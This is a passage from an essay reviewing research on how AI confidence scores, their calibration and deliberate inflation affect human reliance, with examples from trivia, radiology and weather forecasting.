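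The paper also defines calibration loosely, counting an AI as well calibrated if its average confidence equals its average accuracy. A score that varied at random between 55% and 85% would pass this test, even though its 85% answers would be right only 70% of the time. The standard score in the dots experiment would pass too, with an ECE of 0.25. The city experiments show the effect of moving all the scores up or down by ten points, which is a narrower result than the paper's conclusion that AI systems need calibrated confidence.

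### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Dots | City photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | After each of 50 judgments | None, or only after each of ten practice questions |
| What people did | Judged whether the AI was right | Chose between their own answer and the AI's |
| Other evidence | None | The photograph |
| Size of the distortion | Most answers displayed at 50–70% by the overconfident AI were wrong | Average confidence was 10 points too high or too low |

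The size of the distortion probably matters a lot. In the dots experiment, about a third of the overconfident AI's answers had confidence scores from 50% to 70%, and roughly 95% of those answers were wrong. Anyone paying attention would notice within a dozen rounds. In the city experiments, even someone who saw every right answer would struggle to notice the distortion, because an AI that was right 80% of the time would still get seven or fewer of ten practice questions right about a third of the time. Telling 70% accuracy from 80% reliably takes about 140 marked answers.

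The tasks also drew people's attention to different things. People could earn the bonus in the dot task only by working out what the score meant, but in the photograph task they could think about the buildings instead. Whether to switch then depended on their own confidence as well as on the AI.

Jones and colleagues provide a cleaner test of feedback, although their assistants displayed no confidence scores. People had several conversations with an assistant that was always right or always wrong. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation later accepted the right assistant's answers 67% of the time and the wrong assistant's 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. If people can't tell these two assistants apart without feedback, they are unlikely to notice without it that a confidence score is ten points too high.

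Feedback didn't fully solve the problem either. In the experiment with GPT-4.5, people who had just seen the unhelpful assistant get four questions wrong rated it as usually incorrect, but it still persuaded them 61% of the time on a fifth question they had been unsure about.

Jones and colleagues point out that prompt, clear feedback is rare outside the laboratory. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, and the results of career or diet advice may take years to appear and may have many other causes. A radiographer who receives biopsy results every week could learn to correct a distorted score, but someone who asks a chatbot about a different subject every day probably couldn't.

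### Distorting the scores on purpose

A designer could also distort a model's confidence scores deliberately, to compensate for errors in how people use them. The adjustment for prospect theory in the rain and loan experiments was one attempt to do this. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) went further by learning the distortion from data on how people respond to advice.

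The study used four tasks, each with 32 two-option questions: dating paintings, recognizing cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes from census data. People marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice as a mark on the same scale, and could then move their own mark. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated (expected calibration error 0.074). People knew its accuracy but got no feedback on individual questions.

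About half the time, people didn't move their mark. The researchers therefore modelled people's behaviour in two stages. One small neural network predicted whether a person would respond to the advice, and another predicted how far they would move their mark if they did. The inputs included the person's first answer, the advice, and details such as age and sex.

They then looked for the distortion that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers. For advice with confidence c in its chosen option, the displayed confidence d was

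logit d = α × logit c + β

with α and β at or above zero. This formula has the same form as the one Li and Steyvers use for how people interpret scores. As long as α is above zero, it never changes the recommended answer or the order of the scores, so a user who knew α and β could undo it exactly.

For example, setting α to 1 and β to 0.54 raises 60% to 72%, 70% to 80%, 80% to 87% and 90% to 94%. The fitted version had a large β, so even the least certain advice appeared with substantial confidence. The simulated people had mostly ignored advice with low scores.

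The researchers tested the fitted distortion on 50 people per task, split between those who saw the original scores and those who saw inflated ones. Final accuracy was higher with inflated scores on nearly all tasks. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports gains of about 2 to 6 percentage points. In a second test, with people in the UK, the gain was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement was statistically significant across both countries combined.

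### Why inflation helped

Inflation helped because the advice was more accurate than the people receiving it. In the data used to build the behaviour model, people dated paintings correctly 64% of the time alone and 76% after advice. The advice was right about 80% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it. In the later tests, the advice was right 90% of the time for paintings and 87% for cities. Almost anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their accuracy.

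If someone ignores advice displayed below 80%, showing them 80% for answers that are 70% likely to be right makes them follow those answers. This raises their accuracy on those questions by 5 points if they would be right 65% of the time alone, but lowers it by 5 points if they would be right 75% of the time. Simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues fit this explanation, with gains of 0.7 points when the advice was 75% accurate and 3.1 points when it was 85% accurate. The researchers acknowledge that they mostly studied advice that was more accurate than the users, and that they didn't test experts.

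They also show mathematically that the best distortion can raise or lower the score. If a person is too ready to follow advice, the most helpful score may be lower than the true one. The best score therefore depends on the person, but they applied one formula to everyone in their experiments.

A helpful distortion can also become harmful when the stakes change. A user who gains one unit from a right answer and loses six from a wrong one should rely only on answers with a probability of being right above 86%. The example formula displays an 80% probability as 87%. If this user takes the number at face value, they will rely on those answers and lose an average of 0.4 units each time. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest fitting the distortion to the losses from mistakes in high-risk settings, but this works only if everyone who sees the score faces similar losses.

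### Is it honest?

One objection is that a displayed 80% is false if such answers are right 70% of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their altered scores can mislead users, and they say the method isn't currently suitable for practical use. They present it to show that designers should account for human behaviour. But they later argue that it could work in practice with an accurate enough model of the user, and they describe the altered score as a nudge.

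A distorted confidence score misleads anyone who reads the number literally, even if the distortion was chosen to correct people's beliefs. One could still defend the practice on the grounds that honesty depends on what people come to believe. If readers take "80%" to mean 70%, then displaying 80% for an answer that is 70% likely to be right gives them a true belief. But Vodrahalli and colleagues chose their distortion to improve people's final answers, whether or not it made their beliefs about the AI more accurate.

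Li and colleagues worry that a company with an interest in the user's decision could distort confidence scores to work against the user, and they ask whether the industry should forbid the technique or allow it when the intentions are good. Fregosi and colleagues raise concerns about transparency and over-reliance, especially in critical settings where a person remains accountable for the decision. For example, a doctor who has to justify a treatment needs to know what the displayed score meant.

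The distortion may also stop working once people learn about it. Users in the dots experiment corrected for an overconfident AI within 50 rounds, and users of a deliberately inflated score could do the same if they found out which answers were right. The designer would then have to inflate the scores further to get the same effect. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people's behaviour stays the same over time, but note that users may adapt.

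Users who find out that a designer inflated the scores could end up worse off than if the designer had done nothing. In the city experiments, people who learned before they started that their AI was overconfident followed it 46% of the time, compared with 59% for people who knew their AI was well calibrated. Users who discovered that a company had inflated the scores on purpose might react more strongly, though none of these experiments tested that.

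Inflated scores might also make users more confident in their own answers. In their later income-prediction experiment, Li and colleagues found that users' confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's stated confidence. Users who became surer of themselves in this way might go back to ignoring the AI's advice.

A designer who thinks people follow an AI too rarely could tell them so instead of distorting the confidence score. A note such as "people who disagree with this system are usually wrong" gives users a reason to follow the AI more often and lets them judge whether that reason applies to them. The note may work less well than a distorted score, but it doesn't depend on users being unaware of it.

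### Inflated chances of rain

Some commercial weather forecasts have inflated the chance of rain. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 of the American broadcaster's forecasts with the weather at 42 locations between 2004 and 2006. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Most same-day forecasts of 40% or more were accurate enough to take at face value.

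Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 10% would have carried one on all of those 20% days and needed it on about one in 18. A person who minds getting wet can already allow for that by choosing a low threshold, so if the forecaster also raises the stated chance of rain, the same concern is counted twice.

A popular explanation is that forecasters inflated the chance of rain deliberately. According to Gizmodo's *Why do we force weather forecasters to lie to us*, they raise 10% to 20% because nobody pays attention to 10%, and because people forgive unexpected sunshine more easily than unexpected rain. Vodrahalli and colleagues give much the same reasons for inflating low scores. A passage from Nate Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, posted by a reader on the economics site Econlib, also describes the bias as probably deliberate.

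Bickel and Kim suggest a more mundane cause. The channel's forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than editing the probabilities directly. A program then made the smallest changes to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any chance of precipitation below 30% counted as dry, and the program seems to have treated all dry chances as nearly equivalent.

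How fully a viewer can undo the bias depends on which explanation is correct. If forecasters raised every low probability by a fixed rule, a viewer who learned the rule could recover the original numbers. If the editing program merged days that had different chances of rain, a viewer could learn that "20%" means a 5.5% chance of rain on average, but not which of those days were more likely to have rain.

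The bias also changed over time. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) covers almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010. In the earlier data, The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts in the warmer half of the year averaged 26.2%, while rain fell 19.8% of the time. In the later data, the figures were 22.5% and 21.8%, although forecasts for the colder half were still about three points too high. Another commercial forecaster, CustomWeather, erred in the other direction. Its next-day forecasts in the warmer months averaged 26.0%, and rain or other precipitation followed 32.4% of the time. A viewer who had learned to discount The Weather Channel's forecasts would have been wrong to discount CustomWeather's as well.

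## Which conditions must hold for model calibration to produce calibrated trust?

A calibrated score leads to good decisions only if the seven conditions in the table also hold. The first three give the user calibrated beliefs about the model's answers, and the other four turn those beliefs into appropriate reliance.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The score reaches the user when they decide | The user judges the answer by how it sounds, or by a general impression of the model |
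| The score is calibrated on the cases this user meets | A number that is right on average is wrong for this user |
| The user reads the score at face value | The user believes a different number from the one on the screen |
| The score differs between cases on either side of the user's switch point | The user makes the same choice every time |
| The user has a fair view of their own accuracy | The user keeps bad answers of their own or gives up good ones |
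| The user combines the score correctly with what they know | The user counts the same evidence twice, or trusts the model most where it errs |
| The user's action suits the costs of mistakes and of checking | The user checks answers that aren't worth checking and skips checks that are |

### From the score to calibrated belief

If the score is calibrated on this user's cases and the user treats it as the probability that the model is right, the model's calibration error and the reading gap are both zero, so the user's belief matches how often the model is right.

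The confidence score also has to arrive before people decide whether to rely on the model. In the trivia tournament, even a perfect score for the next answer would have come too late to help a team decide whether to mute an AI teammate.

The model must also be calibrated on the questions the user asks. Confidence scores that are calibrated over all questions can be far too high for someone who asks only hard ones, or after the mix of questions changes.

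### A score that varies where the choice changes

A confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well and still be useless to a particular person. Model B, which gave each answer either 95% or 45% confidence, was no more useful than model A to someone who would be right 40% of the time alone, because both confidence levels were above that person's switch point.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) puts a value on knowing how reliable a model is on each task. A user with this information can avoid relying on the model where that would do more harm than good, and the information is worth the losses avoided. The paper calls this value the return to calibration. It is smaller when the model is more reliable overall, and a calibrated score that never varied across tasks would provide no such return.

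People don't always use the information in a confidence score. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave five groups of 20 people ten visual puzzles, each with a missing panel to work out. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six of the ten. The group without AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with it got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for every option to the AI's answer made no significant difference.

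The group that saw the AI's probabilities was right 60.5% of the time, about the same as someone who copied the AI every time. Yet the probabilities could have supported better decisions. Cohen and colleagues found that a rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the person's answer, would have been right 69.5% of the time. They applied the rule to answers they had already collected, so this figure may be optimistic.

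### A fair view of one's own accuracy

To choose between their own answer and the model's, users need to know how likely each is to be right. The model's score gives them only the probability that the model is right, and people often misjudge their own chances. In an earlier experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people got 37% of similar puzzles right alone but rated their confidence at 3.66 out of 5. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they still got only 49.8% right. The more confident someone was in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch.

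*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies on whether calibrating people's confidence in themselves improves how they use an AI. In all three, participants predicted incomes from census data.

In the first study, 94 people each made 20 predictions and then saw the AI's advice, with or without its confidence. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI's scores were calibrated. On ten cases its confidence averaged 60% and it got six right, and on the other ten its confidence averaged 90% and it got nine right. Showing these scores did not make people more accurate overall, as people made fewer errors on the cases the AI got wrong but more on the cases it got right.

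People with poorly calibrated self-confidence made more mistakes, both when the AI was right (ρ = 0.40) and when it was wrong (ρ = 0.34). This evidence is weaker than it looks because Ma and colleagues counted any wrong final answer as a reliance error, even if the person had given it before seeing the advice. People who are bad at the task would do badly on both measures.

The second study compared three ways of calibrating self-confidence, using 241 people and no AI:

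- One group had to explain why their answer might be wrong.
- Another could bet coins on each answer.
- A third first made 20 practice predictions, learned the right answer after each one, and saw a reliability diagram of their own confidence.

Explaining and feedback improved calibration compared with a control group, but betting did not. Explaining was also more mentally demanding. The control group had the worst calibration but rated its self-confidence as more appropriate than the explaining and feedback groups rated theirs.

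In the third study, 117 people saw the AI's advice and its confidence, and about half of them went through the feedback session first. When they disagreed with the AI, people who had received feedback were more likely than the others to go with whichever side was more confident. They made fewer mistakes when the AI was right, but not when it was wrong, and their final answers were more accurate overall.

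Most of that improvement may have come from practice at the task. The feedback group's first answers were 78% right, above the AI's 75%, and seeing the advice did not significantly raise their accuracy. When they disagreed with the AI, they were no more accurate than the comparison group, which had not had the 20 practice predictions with answers. Yet someone who was right 78% of the time at both levels of AI confidence could have reached 84% by following the AI only on its high-confidence answers.

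*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* reports that the 227 radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment averaged 90.1% accuracy across 15 findings without AI and 90.6% with it. At the same unaided accuracy, radiologists whose self-confidence was one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 percentage points more from the AI, which is as large as the average gain. This is only an association, and it was found when calibration was measured as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and average accuracy. With ECE instead, the association was smaller and not statistically significant.

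Practising with a well-calibrated AI may be a poor way for people to learn how confident to be in their own judgments. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then made judgments without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, another saw calibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0 or 100%, and a third saw only its answers.

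Only the group with the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with its calibration error (the reliability term of the Brier score) falling from about 0.063 to 0.041. People in all three groups were right only about 70% of the time but tended to give extreme probabilities, so they needed to learn caution, and they didn't learn it from seeing probabilities that were justifiably close to certain. But the experiment tested people's unaided judgments, not their reliance on the AI. Someone who took the cautious scores at face value while using the AI would trust it too little.

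### Combining the score with what the user knows

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study made mistakes at this step, although they had seen 50 example cases with the AI's output before starting. Accuracy here means agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists, because many lung conditions have no definitive test.

The AI had an AUC of 0.85 for telling patients with a condition from those without. The best combination of its predictions and the radiologists' own assessments would have reached 0.88. The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account, moving their assessments about 18% closer to them, but did not improve on average.

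In the model that best fitted their behaviour,

log-odds with AI = 0.26 × (shift from the AI's prediction) + 0.88 × log-odds alone

A perfect reasoner would give both terms a weight of 1 and count only the part of the AI's prediction that was new to them, but the radiologists counted the whole prediction.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist puts one patient's chance at 25%, and the AI puts it at 40%. Going from 10% to 40% raises the log-odds by 1.79, so by this formula the radiologist ends up at 38%. If the AI has picked up only what the radiologist has already seen, the radiologist's estimate should stay at 25%.

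The error can change the treatment. The median radiologist's choices implied that a false alarm was half as bad as a missed condition, which makes follow-up worthwhile above a probability of 33%. The radiologist in the example therefore orders a follow-up that the evidence doesn't justify, even if the AI's 40% is perfectly calibrated. Persuading radiologists to give the AI full weight would make this case worse, because with both weights at 1 the radiologist would estimate a probability of 67%.

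Better-calibrated radiologists would not necessarily avoid the problem. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected each radiologist's probabilities to match how often the conditions were present, the AI still helped in some cases and did harm in others. The experiment didn't vary the AI's calibration, so it can't show how much of the harm a different score would have prevented.

### Costs of mistakes and of checking

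Even someone with the right belief has to decide whether to check the answer. Suppose a model gives an answer with calibrated 90% confidence. A check takes one unit of effort and always catches a mistake in time to avoid all the harm.

| Cost of a mistake | Average cost of following unchecked | Cost of checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 1 | Follow unchecked |
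| 20 units | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 1 | Check |

If a mistake is L times as bad as having to check, checking is worthwhile when confidence is below 1 − 1/L. That threshold is 80% when L is 5, 90% when L is 10, and 95% when L is 20.

The costs also determine which misreadings matter. Someone who reads 90% as 79% will check when a mistake costs 5 units, because they expect to lose 1.05 units by not checking. This wastes half a unit per answer. When a mistake costs 20 units, the same person is right to check. Someone who reads 90% as 96% rightly skips the check when a mistake costs 5 units, but also skips it when a mistake costs 20, which loses an extra unit per answer.

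People can also do the task without the model. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who misjudge an AI that succeeds 65% of the time. Workers who think it succeeds 70% of the time may delegate too much, while those who think it succeeds 60% of the time do more of the work by hand. Underestimating the AI can prevent harmful delegation, but it can also keep workers from benefiting from it.

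How a display presents uncertainty can affect how much people check a model's answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 people answered eight medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on half of them. They could follow links in the model's answer or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information, while the others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words.

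Shading raised people's agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. But agreement rose by about six percentage points whether the model was right or wrong, so people did not become more selective. People checked answers less when they saw scores for each reasoning step. They clicked a link for 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. Their searches were better targeted, since they searched for 34% of the questions the model got wrong and 16% of those it got right.

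None of the displays changed accuracy significantly. Fewer checks led to no clear loss of accuracy, more likely because the checks often failed to find the right answer than because the skipped checks weren't worthwhile. When half of a model's answers are wrong, a fully reliable check is worthwhile if a mistake is more than twice as bad as the effort of checking. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. In the example with 90% confidence and a 20-unit mistake, a check that catches only half of mistakes is no better than not checking. The scores were also not selected for good calibration, so the study tests ways of displaying uncertainty rather than the effect of calibration.

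### Which conditions suffice, and which can be replaced?

Suppose the user sees the model's confidence score before deciding, and the score is calibrated within each group of cases that look the same to the user, not just overall. Suppose also that the user takes the score at face value, knows how often their own answer is right in the same cases, and picks the option with the lowest expected loss. Then no one with the same information could do better on average, because these probabilities and losses determine the best choice in every case.

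A calibrated score can support appropriate reliance even if it doesn't discriminate between correct and incorrect answers, although discrimination determines how much the score can help. A user who sees 70% confidence on every answer and would be correct less often alone is right to follow every answer, so their reliance is appropriate under Fok and Weld's definition.

These conditions are sufficient together, but most have substitutes. Someone who misreads a score can learn what it means from feedback, as people did in the dots experiment. Someone who knows the model's record can correct a miscalibrated score if the record comes from similar cases.

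People can sometimes use an explanation to check an answer themselves instead of relying on the model's confidence score. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. ChatGPT-5 answered six correctly.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 47.0% |
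| An explanation by a human expert | 55.5% |
| An explanation by the AI | 72.5% |

Only the people who saw the AI's explanations did better than they would have by copying its answers. When the AI was wrong on a logic question, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for people who saw a language model's explanations of the visual puzzles. Readers can more easily check a written argument against a logic question than a description of shapes against a visual puzzle. The poor result for probabilities is weak evidence about calibrated scores, because each group had only 20 people and the questions were chosen so that the AI got four in ten wrong, which may have made its probabilities overconfident.

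The trivia players used other substitutes. Gor and colleagues coded the reasons teams gave for 1,440 decisions about AI suggestions. Teams cited a confidence score in only 2.2% of decisions, and those decisions were right 52.3% of the time. They relied on their own knowledge in 35.0% of decisions and were right in 92.4% of those. More than half the time, they relied on whether their two AI teammates agreed. This usually worked well, but when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time.

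Teams also learned which AI to believe. When their AI teammates disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at the start of the tournament and 75.0% by the end. An AI's track record was less helpful for deciding when to mute it. Teams gained 79% of the points that perfect muting would have earned them, but made only 9% of their muting decisions at the best moment. When they muted an AI too early, they were almost ten questions early on average.

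An organization can also make some of the judgments for the user. Agarwal and colleagues worked out how best to assign X-rays to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI, based on the AI's prediction. For one common finding, the AI alone should handle almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should handle about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Many more cases would go to radiologists with the AI if radiologists correctly combined its prediction with their own assessment. Under such a rule, radiologists also don't need to judge their own accuracy, because the hospital has measured it.

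A designer can also turn scores into recommended actions, as long as those actions have similar consequences for all users. Most of these substitutes require the user, the designer or the hospital to find out which answers were right. Without that information, users depend much more on the model's calibration and on reading its score literally.

### A diagnostic aid

Suppose a hospital installs a diagnostic aid that estimates the probability of a collapsed lung from each chest X-ray. About 10% of the patients have one. The radiologist decides whether to order a CT scan, which always reveals a collapsed lung. Missing one is 20 times as bad as doing a scan, so a scan is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 5%. A trial that compared patients' outcomes with and without the aid would show whether it helped, but finding out why it didn't would take more specific measurements.

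The aid may not display its score when the radiologist needs it. If it shows nothing below 10%, the radiologist can't tell a patient with a score of 1% from one with a score of 9%, although only the patient at 9% needs a scan. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, warns that the risk of missing a cancer may be highest after a "clean" AI result, because it can make radiologists search the image less thoroughly. The hospital can use the aid's logs to count how many reports radiologists completed without seeing a score, then follow up those patients to count the collapsed lungs the radiologists missed.

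The hospital has to test calibration by comparing scores with outcomes among its own patients. Scores near 5% matter most, and estimating the true rate at those scores to within two percentage points takes about 460 patients. Doctors would not normally scan patients below 5%, so the hospital would have to scan a random sample of them. It should repeat the test when its patients or the software change. Diagnostic Imaging also recommends regular local audits, especially after updates.

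Radiologists may not believe the scores. To check, the hospital can show them a score without an X-ray and ask how many of 100 patients with that score they think have a collapsed lung. If the X-ray were included, a radiologist with good reason to disagree with the score would seem to have misread it.

The aid could have an excellent AUC because it separates patients it scores at 30% from those it scores at 90%, but both groups need a scan. If it scores every other patient between 6% and 12%, they all need a scan too, and the score never changes the decision. The hospital should therefore count the patients who score below 5% and measure how many of them have a collapsed lung.

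Radiologists may also misjudge how accurate their own readings are. If they record a probability before seeing the aid's score, the hospital can compare each radiologist's probabilities with the outcomes. In an average for the whole department, one radiologist's overconfidence could cancel out another's underconfidence.

The hospital can use the same records to detect double counting if radiologists also enter a final probability. Suppose a radiologist and the aid each estimate a 6% chance of a collapsed lung from the same evidence. Since 10% of all patients have a collapsed lung, each estimate counts slightly against the diagnosis. A radiologist who treats the two estimates as independent will lower the probability to 3.5% and skip a scan that was worth doing. The hospital can check for this error by grouping patients by the radiologist's first probability and the aid's score, then comparing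 the average final probability in each group with the share of patients who had a collapsed lung.

Finally, a radiologist may reach the right probability but act on it badly. The hospital can check for this by finding the final probability at which each radiologist starts ordering scans. If one of them waits until 20%, each patient left unscanned at 15% costs, on average, three times as much as a scan. Recalibrating the aid would not fix this, but a written rule to scan above 5% might.
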